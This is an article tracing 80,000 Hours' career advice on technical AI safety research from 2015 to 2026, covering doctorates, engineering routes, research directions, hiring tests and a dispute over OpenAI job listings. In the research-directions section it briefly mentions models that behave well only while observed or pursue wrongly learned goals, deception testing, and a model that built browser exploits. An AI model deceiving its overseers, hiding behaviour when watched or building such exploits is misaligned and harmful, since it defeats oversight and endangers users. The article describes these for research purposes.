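# The 80,000 Hours career review of technical AI safety research

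## The earlier advice, from doctorates to engineering jobs (2015–2022)

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It publishes research on which of the world's problems most need attention, interviews specialists on a podcast, runs a job board and coaches people one-on-one. One of the careers it recommends most strongly is technical AI safety research, the scientific and engineering work that aims to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. Benjamin Hilton wrote the organisation's main guide to that career in June 2023. By then 80,000 Hours had been giving advice on the subject for more than seven years, and much of that advice was about whether a newcomer needs a doctorate.

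A career review is the organisation's standard write-up of one career path. A typical review covers why the work might matter, what the job involves, its downsides, how readers can judge whether they would be good at it, and how to get in. It also has a "review status", such as "shallow" or "medium-depth" investigation, which shows how much research went into the page.

In the reviews, career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that let a person have more impact later. Personal fit is how well a person would do in a role compared with others who might take it. Neglectedness is how few people and resources already go to a problem. 80,000 Hours considers it because one more person should add more where few are working. In an early profile of AI risk, Robert Wiblin, then the organisation's director of research, estimated spending on the problem at $10 million a year and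 scored it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness.

80,000 Hours ranks AI risk so highly because its staff think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent disaster, and that too few people are working to prevent one. In the problem profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, they guessed the chance at around 10% within 100 years, but were open to expert estimates as low as 0.5% or far above 50%.

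### The doctorate as the default

The first career review of this work dates from December 2015, when people usually called the field "AI risk research". According to the published summary, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines*, many of the people 80,000 Hours coached already wanted to do this research and needed practical guidance. The staff relied on others, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to judge whether the problem deserved the effort. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worry. To prepare the guidance, the staff interviewed leading academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that had worked on the problem since 2005.

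They divided the field into strategic research, forecasting work and technical research. Each needed different people, so they thought economists, philosophers and historians could contribute as well as computer scientists and mathematicians. Later reviews of this career cover only technical research.

According to the interviews, some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, also found it harder to identify researchers they wanted to hire than to raise money. 80,000 Hours called these organisations "talent constrained", and added that the situation was recent and might reverse. The money was new. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's survey of the field from that August, records a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for outside researchers, at a time when MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget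 of about $1 million a year. The evidence of a talent shortage came from people who run research organisations. They know whether they can fill their vacancies, but they are less reliable on how many more researchers the field as a whole could use, and they have an interest in attracting more applicants.

80,000 Hours set a high bar for personal fit. A good candidate cared about the issues, enjoyed philosophical questions and liked doing research. For technical work, the candidate also had to be in, or realistically able to do well in, a "top 20" PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. 80,000 Hours called a PhD the natural next step but said some people could skip it. It also warned of professional risk, because the wider academic community did not yet respect the field or treat it as part of its own. Anyone who later gave up the research would still have good options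 in the technology industry.

In August 2016 the organisation added a reading list, *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), by Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who later joined the AI company DeepMind. Leike listed textbooks and lecture courses on subjects from statistics to formal logic for students planning a degree, and wrote that researchers usually needed a PhD to get hired. He told students to master their discipline first and turn to safety in the last year or two of the doctorate.

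Richard Batty reviewed the machine learning PhD in 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs*, published in June 2017. In machine learning, programmers choose the rules by which software learns from data, instead of specifying its behaviour step by step. The year before, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had used it to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The review is labelled a "shallow investigation", which seems fair, since Batty relied heavily on one professor's online guide to computer science PhDs and talked to several people with experience of the degree, including research scientists at DeepMind and the co-founder of a robotics start-up.

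Batty's main reason for recommending the degree was that machine learning might be the most important technology of the next decade, and relatively few people understood it. A graduate could go into AI safety research, where he saw a shortage of skilled people, or into AI policy, where technical training brings credibility. Readers who disagreed about AI risk could use the same skills on other problems. His example was TREWScore, a system from Johns Hopkins University that identifies hospital patients at high risk of septic shock hours before standard screening does. He also valued the intellectual freedom of the work, and he thought the degree was a safe choice because industry jobs paid so well.

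Batty took his pay figures from the salary website Paysa, which put the median total compensation of a machine learning engineer at $150,000 in June 2017, with the top tenth earning $240,000 or more. He expected people with doctorates to be towards the upper end, but the figures cannot confirm this because they include engineers with only a bachelor's or master's degree. He also advised that a master's was enough for most industry jobs outside research, even at Google, and that a PhD probably wasn't worth the time for anyone who wanted one of those jobs. The salaries were therefore a much stronger reason to learn machine learning than to take a doctorate in it. He suggested "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, only as a temporary or backup plan.

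A PhD took five or six years in the United States, with classes in the first two. In Britain it took about four years, all spent on research, but universities there often wanted a master's first. Applicants needed at least probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra, usually from a degree in a quantitative subject.

Beyond that, Batty reported, admission depended almost entirely on showing that one could do good research. He told students to start early, as undergraduates if possible, and to aim for one or two publications before finishing their degree. They should at least complete a paper, published or not, which he thought important enough to justify graduating late. Letters of recommendation should come from active researchers whom the selectors knew, and should describe research potential rather than performance in class. Grades mattered much less. A US grade-point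 average of about 3.6 was enough, and a higher one helped little compared with more research experience.

He favoured deep learning as a research topic, which uses networks loosely inspired by the brain and was behind many of the recent successes. He also suggested reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that programmers define. He thought places in reinforcement learning might be easier to get because deep learning was drawing so much attention. Students who preferred an application, such as computer vision or speech recognition, could choose fairly freely as long as they learned the underlying methods.

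Batty warned that doctoral students often struggle with isolation and a lack of structure. The field was also becoming crowded. About 700 people had signed up for MIT's introductory machine learning course that spring, and the professor set extra homework to reduce the number. Batty's strongest warning was that a student who drops out loses most of the value of the PhD. The next paragraph of the current page mentions two people who dropped out of their doctorates and quickly found valuable engineering jobs, but 80,000 Hours must have added that later. The two are almost certainly Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, whom the organisation interviewed in November 2018.

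### The turn to engineering

*Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a conversation from March, was the first of the year's two interviews on the subject. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems aim at what people want them to aim at. Leike, by then a research scientist at DeepMind, still recommended a machine learning PhD because the field was shortest of people with that training. DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more researchers with a doctorate or equivalent experience, but could not find enough who also cared about safety.

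Leike valued a PhD for the skills it represented rather than for the certificate. In his view, even good online courses did not teach people how to do research. People who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed. He also thought that newcomers hurried into safety topics before they had the skills, partly because they worried too much about doing capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. He told them to concentrate on career capital.

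He made an exception for research engineers, who build the software and run the experiments that the research needs. They had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the literature, but a PhD was "not strictly required" for some of these jobs.

The same division of labour explains a small disagreement between Leike and Dario Amodei, who led the safety team at OpenAI and had appeared on the podcast the year before. Amodei had suggested that people test whether research suited them by building the models in recent papers and seeing how quickly they could do it and whether they had fun. This test finds good engineers, but Leike pointed out that DeepMind had engineers to build the models. He would have looked for other signs, such as a habit of returning to questions that nobody can answer and a knack for explaining new ideas clearly, which help identify people who might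 set a research direction.

80,000 Hours turned Amodei's approach into a career plan. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed two engineers who had abandoned doctorates. One of them, Olsson, had spent three years on computational neuroscience at New York University and found the work solitary and the feedback slow. She wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly, did a trial project for the company in her afternoons and evenings, and joined as a software engineer. By the time of the interview, she had moved to the research group Google Brain.

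Ziegler left his PhD more quickly, going on leave from Stanford's machine learning program after two weeks. He had been accepted on the strength of undergraduate research in a different area and had a lot of catching up to do. He also had no safety research ideas of his own that he thought would make a real difference. The deciding factor was a false alarm about a heart condition from a genetic test. After a couple of months off, he decided to apply for engineering jobs and asked Amodei how to prepare.

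Ziegler then spent about six weeks studying, whereas the PhD might have taken six years. Olsson described this process in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), the 80,000 Hours guide that accompanied the interview. Ziegler and a housemate worked from a list of key papers in deep reinforcement learning, which combines the two methods that Batty had recommended. They got through 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it.

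Then they rebuilt a handful of the main algorithms from scratch, spending two to ten days on each. They tried each algorithm on a very easy task before moving to harder tasks, such as Atari games. When an algorithm only partly worked, they checked the code for bugs and tracked measurements of its behaviour, instead of only adjusting its settings. They kept working on one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's public version. Ziegler got the job at OpenAI, and MIRI also made him an offer. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematical basics.

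Olsson generalised from this. For some engineering posts on safety teams, she wrote, a good software engineer needed no preparation at all. The requirements were a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety, usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and enough skill to pass Google's interview for software engineers. Other posts called for experience of building and debugging machine learning systems, and she expected that to take at least 200 hours of focused work after the basics. (Six ordinary working weeks come to 240.)

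She advised applicants to choose a subfield that mattered to a particular team, read a few dozen of the subfield's key papers and reimplement a few of the algorithms from them. She recommended emailing the team first, so that its manager could steer the applicant away from skills the job didn't require. She considered breadth and original research unimportant. Applicants didn't need to focus on safety at this stage either, since well-known algorithms were probably better to learn from. In the interview she said that people who set out to "learn reinforcement learning" can never tell whether they have finished, so it is better to have a goal they can check, such as making a particular algorithm play Atari games.

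Ziegler and Olsson also explained why safety teams had jobs for such people. OpenAI's safety team, then about six people, was scaling up its experiments on training AI systems from human feedback. Ziegler took over coding that senior researchers had been doing themselves, which gave them more time to think. The team had just opened a post for a general software engineer, with no machine learning required, whose work would include building websites to collect human feedback and making experiments run faster. An engineer could also join a research programme that someone else had designed, which solved the problem that had troubled Ziegler at Stanford. Olsson said that some questions in AI safety were ready for engineers in 2018, but others were so unformed that experienced researchers needed to work on them first.

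Ziegler's six weeks of preparation are not directly comparable to six years of doctoral study. He already had a computer science degree from MIT, strong software skills and a record good enough for Stanford. The six weeks prepared him to interview for an engineering job, while the doctorate would have trained him to run his own research, which he said he still hoped to grow into. Two successes are also too few to judge how often the route fails, and 80,000 Hours gave no count of the people who tried it and failed. The interview did show that the route existed and that at least two employers would hire from it, which was news to many readers who had assumed a doctorate was necessary.

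### The 2021 review

The next career review, *AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021), kept the older order instead of putting engineering first. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, posted this short "medium-depth" review on 23 November 2021 to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours came from. According to the forum's topic page on AI safety, the original dates from October, and 80,000 Hours rated AI safety research a "priority path", among the most promising careers it had found.

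Todd divided the jobs into research and engineering. The aim was to get a job at one of the top centres, in industry, academia or a nonprofit, and eventually become a research lead, who proposes projects, sets direction and manages a team. The usual first step was a machine learning PhD at a good school. Academic centres and DeepMind would probably require one for research roles, which made up a large share of the best positions. Engineers didn't need a PhD and could take a master's or train in industry instead. Money was plentiful by then, and the field mainly lacked people able to use it.

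As a test of fit, Todd asked whether the reader had a chance of getting into a top five graduate school in machine learning. In 2015 the threshold had been the top 20. He said this was not a requirement, and his own examples support this. The review profiles three people on this path, Olsson, Ziegler and Chris Olah, none of whom reached the work by finishing a PhD. Olah, a machine learning researcher, has no undergraduate degree.

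The forum copy recommends a step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith that appeared only in 2022, so someone revised the text after Todd first posted it, and other sentences may also be later than the date on the copy. 80,000 Hours updated its advice on engineering in February 2022, adding a note to Olsson's guide that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018 and that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than she had implied.

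The sentence about the PhD was there on 12 August 2023, when a reader named Tyler Johnston quoted it in a comment and doubted that it still held. He had heard the same from several people and cited one of them, Leike, at length. Leike had argued for the doctorate in 2018 but had now told the podcast that newcomers did not need one "at all". He added that anyone thinking of starting a PhD might not have that much time and should work on the problem directly. Johnston asked whether the review should say more about other routes, and about the drawbacks of a PhD given plausible estimates of when AI will transform society or automate most work. Hilton's much longer review, with its own advice on doctorates, had come out two months before, and the link at the top of Todd's post now leads to it.

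## The 2023 review: the case for the work, the research named and where to do it

80,000 Hours replaced Todd's review with the page now titled *AI safety technical research*. Benjamin Hilton published it in June 2023 and based much of it on the guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith that the forum copy of Todd's review also recommends. Like Todd's, it is labelled a "medium-depth investigation". Three people reviewed it: Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI; Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that concentrates on theory; and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. All three of their employers were on the review's list of recommended organisations. They could catch technical mistakes and bad advice about hiring, but were unlikely to doubt that the field deserved more people.

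Hilton declared two interests in his footnotes. Jacob Hilton, whose deep learning course he suggests, is his brother. Holden Karnofsky, whose writing on how to align AI he cites, co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving. The latest version of 80,000 Hours' companion review on jobs at AI companies, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), adds that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That information would also have been useful to readers of the main review, which recommends both companies as places to work.

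### The argument

Hilton started from the possibility that machine learning systems will become powerful enough to transform society within a few decades. He thought the worst risks came largely from misalignment. A misaligned system might make and carry out plans that leave humanity unable to influence its own future, which he counted as an existential threat. Even if researchers prevented this, governments or others could still misuse the technology.

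Hilton thought technical methods of preventing dangerous behaviour were among the most promising of the many ways to reduce these risks. Very few people were working on them. He judged the problem "moderately tractable", though with a lot of uncertainty, and concluded that the work might be the most valuable career available to someone who suits it.

The judgement about tractability has the least support. Hilton set two conditions for a useful solution. It has to leave a system about as useful as its less safe competitors, because otherwise companies won't adopt it, and it has to keep working as systems improve. He thought a solution that met both conditions might be difficult to find. He was optimistic because the field was young and new research directions kept appearing. Those are good reasons to think there is plenty left to try, but they only weakly support the view that any of it will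 succeed.

To assess neglectedness, he used a 2022 estimate that the equivalent of around 300 people were working full-time on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. He reached the figure "after making a number of assumptions", and his 90% confidence interval was 76 to 536.

The total also depends on whom one includes. Hilton pointed out that a lot of useful academic work, such as research on hidden backdoors in models, isn't labelled as being about existential risk. His conclusion doesn't depend on a precise number, though. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. Even 536 safety researchers would have been fewer than a tenth of that.

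A bigger difficulty is that the field may not have had room for the people Hilton wanted to send it. He listed a strong need for researchers and engineers as an advantage of the career, and a shortage of managers, which made jobs hard to get, as a drawback. If managers are scarce, a small field can turn away good applicants, and a new person adds most when they can manage others.

### Who does what

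This may be why Hilton thought research leads probably had more impact than research contributors. He didn't argue the point separately, but a good lead picks the questions and gives several other people useful work. He also thought personal fit mattered more than the type of role, so moving into a lead role might not be an improvement for an excellent engineer.

In empirical research, contributors spend much of their time programming. A team might come up with a way to test whether an existing model behaves safely, and then someone has to build, run and debug the test. Leads program less, but they need a better grasp of theory and what researchers call "taste", a sense of which experiments are worth doing.

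Theoretical researchers reason about systems that may not exist yet. They look for a property that would make a learning algorithm safe, then try to design an algorithm that has it, or a way to check whether a given system does. Many of them mainly prove theorems and develop mathematical frameworks. ARC's first project, for example, was on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an advanced AI system to report honestly what it believes.

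Hilton found few jobs for contributors to theoretical research. ARC had some, as did small groups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but he thought most people in such roles were doctoral students. He described empirical and theoretical work as two ends of a spectrum, and noted that at some large companies it was getting harder to tell leads from contributors.

### The research directions

Hilton lists seven promising approaches, starting with learning from human feedback at scale. Companies already train models on people's ratings of their answers, but this stops working once people can no longer tell whether an answer is good, so researchers look for ways to make judging easier. In "debate", two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. In "iterated amplification", a person breaks a hard task into easier parts,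 gets AI help with each part, and uses the combined result to train a more capable assistant. Hilton also included assistants that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it by interacting with them.

Threat modelling means working out how AI systems could cause harm, partly by demonstrating that harm in controlled conditions. Some researchers test whether a model has a dangerous capability. ARC's evaluations team, now a separate nonprofit called METR, did this with GPT-4. Others study whether a model would actually cause harm, for instance because it learned the wrong goal in training and pursues that goal in new situations.

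Capability tests can now be very concrete. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that hadn't yet reached users. The test doesn't show whether a model would try this without being told to, but that is little reassurance when many people can download the model and might tell it to.

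Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model does what it does in terms people can understand. Those working on mechanistic interpretability look for the parts of a network that represent particular ideas and trace how they affect each other. A reliable method could expose a model that behaves well only while it is being observed. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets and found that it represents possible rhymes internally before it starts the second line. When they suppressed its representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it was not yet reliable enough to use as a safety check.

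Hilton gave his other four directions less space. Work against misuse includes training models to be hard to use for dangerous purposes. Robustness research tries to ensure that a network that behaves well on familiar inputs also behaves well on new ones. Researchers in cooperative AI study how individually safe systems could still produce bad outcomes when they interact. The last direction is unified safety plans, which combine several techniques into a proposal for building an entire safe system. Hilton cited the researcher Evan Hubinger's survey of 11 such proposals and Karnofsky's essay on aligning AI that arrives very soon.

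People in the field disagree strongly about which of these approaches will work. Hilton warned readers that whatever they chose, some colleagues would probably consider it useless. He recommended being slow to dismiss other people's research and uncertain about one's own.

### Companies, universities and nonprofits

For empirical work, Hilton thought people learned most at places that combine high-quality engineering with cutting-edge research. He named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three. Staff there can also study stronger models than outsiders can, and they have more computing power and better experimental infrastructure.

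Universities offer more independence. Professors lead their own research, though they also teach and supervise students. They need a PhD, which many jobs at companies and nonprofits don't require. Nonprofits fill some of the gaps between universities and companies. FAR AI takes on projects that are too expensive for academics and not yet ready for companies to commercialise, and METR's staff test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, with a few more in university cities such as Boston and Pittsburgh.

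The review gives little evidence on pay. Hilton's only figure was a median of $222,000 a year for software engineers in the Bay Area in 2020, from the salary website Levels.fyi. It covers all software engineers there, and it was three years old when he published. He thought it might be too low for AI companies and safety nonprofits. He said he was guessing that safety researchers in academia are paid less.

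Hilton considered the risk of doing harm the most serious drawback. People who join an AI company to learn, or even to do safety research, may end up helping it build dangerous systems sooner. He discussed this in the first version of the companion review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, also from June 2023. He regarded advancing capabilities in general as "probably harmful" because society has less time to prepare if dangerous AI arrives earlier.

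He also gave reasons to doubt this. Capabilities work and safety work are hard to separate. A careful company that stays ahead might keep less careful ones out of the field. Delay could backfire if computing power kept accumulating, because progress might be faster and more dangerous when it resumed. 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people about the question, and the 11 who responded disagreed with each other. Hilton guessed that 80,000 Hours should sometimes recommend jobs that might harmfully advance capabilities. He argued that junior staff have little effect either way and gain a lot of career capital. He described the three leading companies as "reasonably inclined towards safety".

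80,000 Hours became more worried over the following year. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, wrote that events since the first version had prompted the rewrite, several of them involving OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, but he returned within days and the board was replaced. In spring 2024 senior safety staff resigned, reportedly because OpenAI hadn't given their "superalignment" team the 20% of its computing power it had publicly promised. It also emerged that the company had used financial pressure to stop departing employees from criticising it.

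The rewrite appeared in August 2024. In the summary, "many roles" with a high potential to reduce risk became "some roles". The first version listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety as an advantage, but 80,000 Hours now advises that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It recommends safety research, information security and some governance and policy jobs. It advises against nearly everything else, including sales, communications and operations, unless readers have great confidence in the company's leadership.

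Even the recommended jobs can speed up AI development. Training models on human feedback began as an alignment technique, but it also made them much more useful as products. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but admits that people disagree about which research does.

80,000 Hours rejects the argument that taking a harmful job does no extra damage because the company would have hired someone else. A company that offers somebody a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent. The same reasoning suggests that safety hires aren't interchangeable either.

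The rewrite also warns that high pay, with rewards for staying longer, can make such a job hard to leave, and that colleagues can gradually change someone's mind about the risks without offering good arguments. Governments and independent evaluators may be wary of applicants who still own shares in a company they would assess. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit. It also lists many more alternatives than existed in 2023, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

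### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

80,000 Hours also advertises these jobs on its job board. In the forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic complained that the board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety even when they looked like lobbying or engineering support, and didn't warn applicants about the companies' past behaviour. Hilton replied in February 2024 that a non-safety job at an AI company could be the best next step for some readers, and that this was the main reason for listing such jobs.

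The argument became much more prominent that summer. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, published on 3 July, Raemon (2024) cited the broken promise about computing power, the agreements that silenced former staff, and a former board member's account of Altman misleading the board. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but said they would need a clear plan and enough independence to stick to it, which a job board can't select for. Raemon did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing an article on how to weigh up such jobs, but thought OpenAI should have to earn back its place on the board through actions that required sacrifice.

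Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied within two hours. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety, and about a month earlier he had limited its listings to information security and direct safety work. But he didn't see a listing as an endorsement of the employer. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is safer if those models don't leak.

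This is a good argument for the security jobs, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's sincerity, and Raemon conceded that it was reasonable. The alignment jobs are harder to justify. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one advertised "alignment" post was really capabilities work, and asked how Barnes would know. Barnes said he went by the team's description, which he didn't expect to be a straightforward lie. He would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to one less focused on safety. Both conditions can be checked, but a new employee could spend a year in the wrong job before the first was met.

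Another commenter asked what the listing achieved, since anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI has already heard of the company. An advert from 80,000 Hours might mainly reassure people who were hesitating. Barnes agreed that implied endorsement could be a problem and rewrote the disclaimers.

In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed 28 open roles at OpenAI, 39 at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, with a note for each company that it lists only safety, policy and security jobs there. It listed 33 in total at FAR AI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, three of the nonprofits it recommends as alternatives. Williams (2026) repeats the wider complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the whole movement has grown too close to AI companies.

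## The 2023 review: skills, tests of fit and ways in

Much of Hilton's 80,000 Hours review is based on Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Rogers-Smith wrote in the guide that he had "straight-up copied" material from Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Catherine Olsson and others. Shah and Gleave also reviewed Hilton's article, so their approval isn't independent confirmation of the advice.

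### What to learn, and in what order

Hilton told beginners to start with Python, the programming language that machine learning engineers use most. He estimated that a complete beginner could take less than 20 minutes to write a program that reminds them to take a break every two hours. After that, they can take a free online course, study programming at university or learn during an internship. Coding bootcamps aim to get people well-paid jobs within a couple of months, but Hilton mentioned a complaint that their graduates lack a deep understanding of computer science.

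The next subjects are calculus, linear algebra and probability. A neural network stores what it has learned as large arrays of numbers, which linear algebra describes, and training uses calculus to work out how to change each number to reduce errors. Most quantitative degrees cover all three. Hilton advised people studying alone to focus on the exercises, which he thought were more useful than a textbook's explanations.

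Maths comes second because deep learning builds on it, but Hilton considered it much less important than programming and basic, practical machine learning. He didn't explain why, but the likely reason is that most of the jobs are for programmers in empirical research, and standard software does the calculus for them. Theoretical research is the exception, since maths is most of the job. Rogers-Smith thought people could follow deep learning with very basic maths and could comfortably start after a semester of classes, though weak foundations would eventually cause trouble. Shah has since told Wiblin that building safety features into Google's Gemini models increases the demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research.

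The third step is basic deep learning with PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. Hilton's first network classified handwritten characters from MNIST, a standard collection, and he recommended this as a first exercise. He also warned against studying too much in advance. Jobs vary a lot in what they require, and people learn a great deal on the job, so it is worth asking what a job requires before spending hundreds of hours preparing for it.

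Knowledge of safety itself comes last. Some engineering jobs require little of it, but Hilton thought the basics would help people get a job and avoid doing harm. Anyone who wants to choose useful projects has to learn the field eventually. He doubted that universities taught it yet, so he suggested podcasts, videos and online courses. The seminar programme that Rogers-Smith recommended took about 40 hours over eight weeks, much less time than a beginner would need to learn the programming or the maths.

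### The tests of fit

Hilton recommended that readers try the first few steps and ask people in the field for an honest opinion. People are often too polite to give one, so Rogers-Smith suggested that readers make bad news easier to deliver, for example by explaining how helpful it would be for them to switch early to something they do better.

For particular jobs, Hilton relied on what employers had published. DeepMind gave a "rough test" for research engineers in a May 2022 hiring post. It would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could "reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours", which means writing the code for somebody else's method and getting similar results. DeepMind included the test because people often overestimated what it was looking for. It didn't expect research engineers to have a PhD, or any applicant to have read hundreds of papers and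 blog posts about alignment.

The second test is for software engineers. Hilton wrote that a hiring manager at Anthropic would want to interview people straight away if, with a few weeks' work, they could write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library. The test comes from *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), where Andy Jones asked only for "a new feature" or "a serious bug". Hilton used the harder wording in one part of the review and the original in another. He omitted the second half of the test, in which Jones asked engineers for their thoughts on AI and the future and looked for a nuanced, well-considered answer.

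Hilton also left out an important caveat from Rogers-Smith, who had stressed that Jones was describing someone Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in the first week. Someone who fails the test may still become that good, and Jones himself asked readers whether they could get there with a month or two of effort. When a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post worried that the question about the future would reward smooth talkers, Jones replied that he meant engineers to apply the test to themselves.

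For theorists, Hilton asked whether they could have got into a top 10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science if they had planned their undergraduate years around it. He added four signs of a good fit from the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*, a post from early 2022:

- creativity, such as having ideas for solving ARC's problem of getting AI systems to report honestly what they believe
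- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts
- broad knowledge of maths and computer science
- having thought a lot about alignment, especially for very powerful systems

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was open to hiring people with no research background. But it had two researchers and hoped to hire one or two more, so even a reader with all four signs had a small chance of a job there. The signs also went out of date soon after Hilton published them. In June 2023, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* announced a new hiring round with "more of a need" for a strong theoretical background. Applicants began with a three-hour test of maths and computer science puzzles. Readers would probably learn more about their fit by trying similar puzzles than by asking themselves whether they are creative.

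People who want to lead research could ask whether they would get into a good machine learning PhD. Hilton thought a top 20 programme would require something like a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Workshops are usually easier to get into than full conferences. This estimate comes from Rogers-Smith, who called it very rough and said the bar for a top 10 programme was higher. In the summary, Hilton nonetheless uses being able to get into a top 10 programme as the sign that someone is on track to lead research. Rogers-Smith also admitted that getting two publications before the final year of a degree takes luck. A student who falls short may only have lacked a supervisor with enough time.

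### Ways into empirical research

Hilton advised both future leads and contributors to become very good software engineers, usually by working at a large technology company or a promising start-up. Many research jobs also require machine learning engineering. He thought the best way to learn it was in a job, ideally at a leading AI company, despite the risk of doing harm there.

Those who can't get such a job yet can practise by replicating papers. This is easier than inventing something new because they already know that the method works and what a good result looks like. Ziegler had replicated deep reinforcement learning papers in 2018, but Rogers-Smith suggested starting instead by using existing code to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A harder project was to write a transformer, the network design behind such models, from scratch. He quoted a Redwood Research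 staff member who thought anyone able to do that in PyTorch should probably be talking to Redwood already.

A software engineer with 12 spare hours a week would need 25 weeks, or nearly six months, to finish a 300-hour replication of a paper. Hilton thought strong software engineers could apply for contributor jobs right away, even without a machine learning background, so on his advice the engineer should first check whether the replication is necessary. If it is, they should learn basic deep learning and then get feedback on which paper to replicate. Hilton recommended getting this feedback for any replication of more than about 100 hours, and suggested that people could even ask the company they hoped to join.

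Hilton had less advice for the 25 weeks themselves. He warned that replications can be hard and linked to Matthew Rahtz's account of one. Rogers-Smith suggested keeping someone else's working code to hand and looking for a mentor. The engineer should keep applying for jobs in the meantime, since Hilton didn't think people needed to know everything first. Afterwards, they should put the code on GitHub or write a blog post about it, so that employers can see what they did. If the replication succeeds, they will roughly have met DeepMind's test. Someone working on it for 40 hours a week would finish in seven and a half weeks, and Rogers-Smith encouraged people to apply for grants to work on it full time.

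Bootcamps and mentored programmes provide the supervision that self-study lacks. Redwood ran a machine learning bootcamp called MLAB. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) uses Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with researchers. The review gives no acceptance rates, but these places can be as hard to get as a job. A rejected MLAB applicant quoted the rejection message in a comment on Jones's post. It said that about 500 people had applied for 30 places, which Redwood had already increased from 20.

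Research leads need more research experience. They can start as contributors and move up, or go through academia. For students who want a PhD, Hilton suggested a research master's, an internship in a machine learning group or, if necessary, a year or two as a research assistant. He advised them to read a group's papers before writing to it, and to try contacting its doctoral students and postdocs, who are more likely to reply than professors. Applicants will still eventually need references from professors, and a professor who has time to supervise them is better than the most famous one. AI safety internships can be harder to publish from, which is a drawback for PhD applicants.

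### Ways into theoretical research

Hilton found it harder to give concrete advice about theory, where there are fewer jobs. His main source, Rogers-Smith, apologised several times for not knowing much about the area. A PhD in maths or theoretical computer science is fairly common even among theorists in industry. Another path is to lead empirical research first and then move into theory.

Hilton suggested that readers try the work out by reading about a topic for perhaps 10 to 100 hours, then spending another 10 to 100 hours trying to come up with new ideas about it. At 12 hours a week, that could take anywhere from less than two weeks to nearly 17, a range too wide to plan around. Rogers-Smith had suggested about 50 hours for each stage. He told readers not to be too discouraged if they had little to say at the end, because the main purpose was to find out whether they enjoyed the work.

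He also warned that theory is riskier, with fewer transferable skills and less credibility outside the field. For conceptual work, he thought the best option was probably to work under a strong researcher, the second best to do a good PhD, and the third to work independently. The Alignment Research Center now offers something close to the first option. It takes on most of its researchers as visitors for about ten weeks before deciding whether to keep them.

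### Whether to do a PhD

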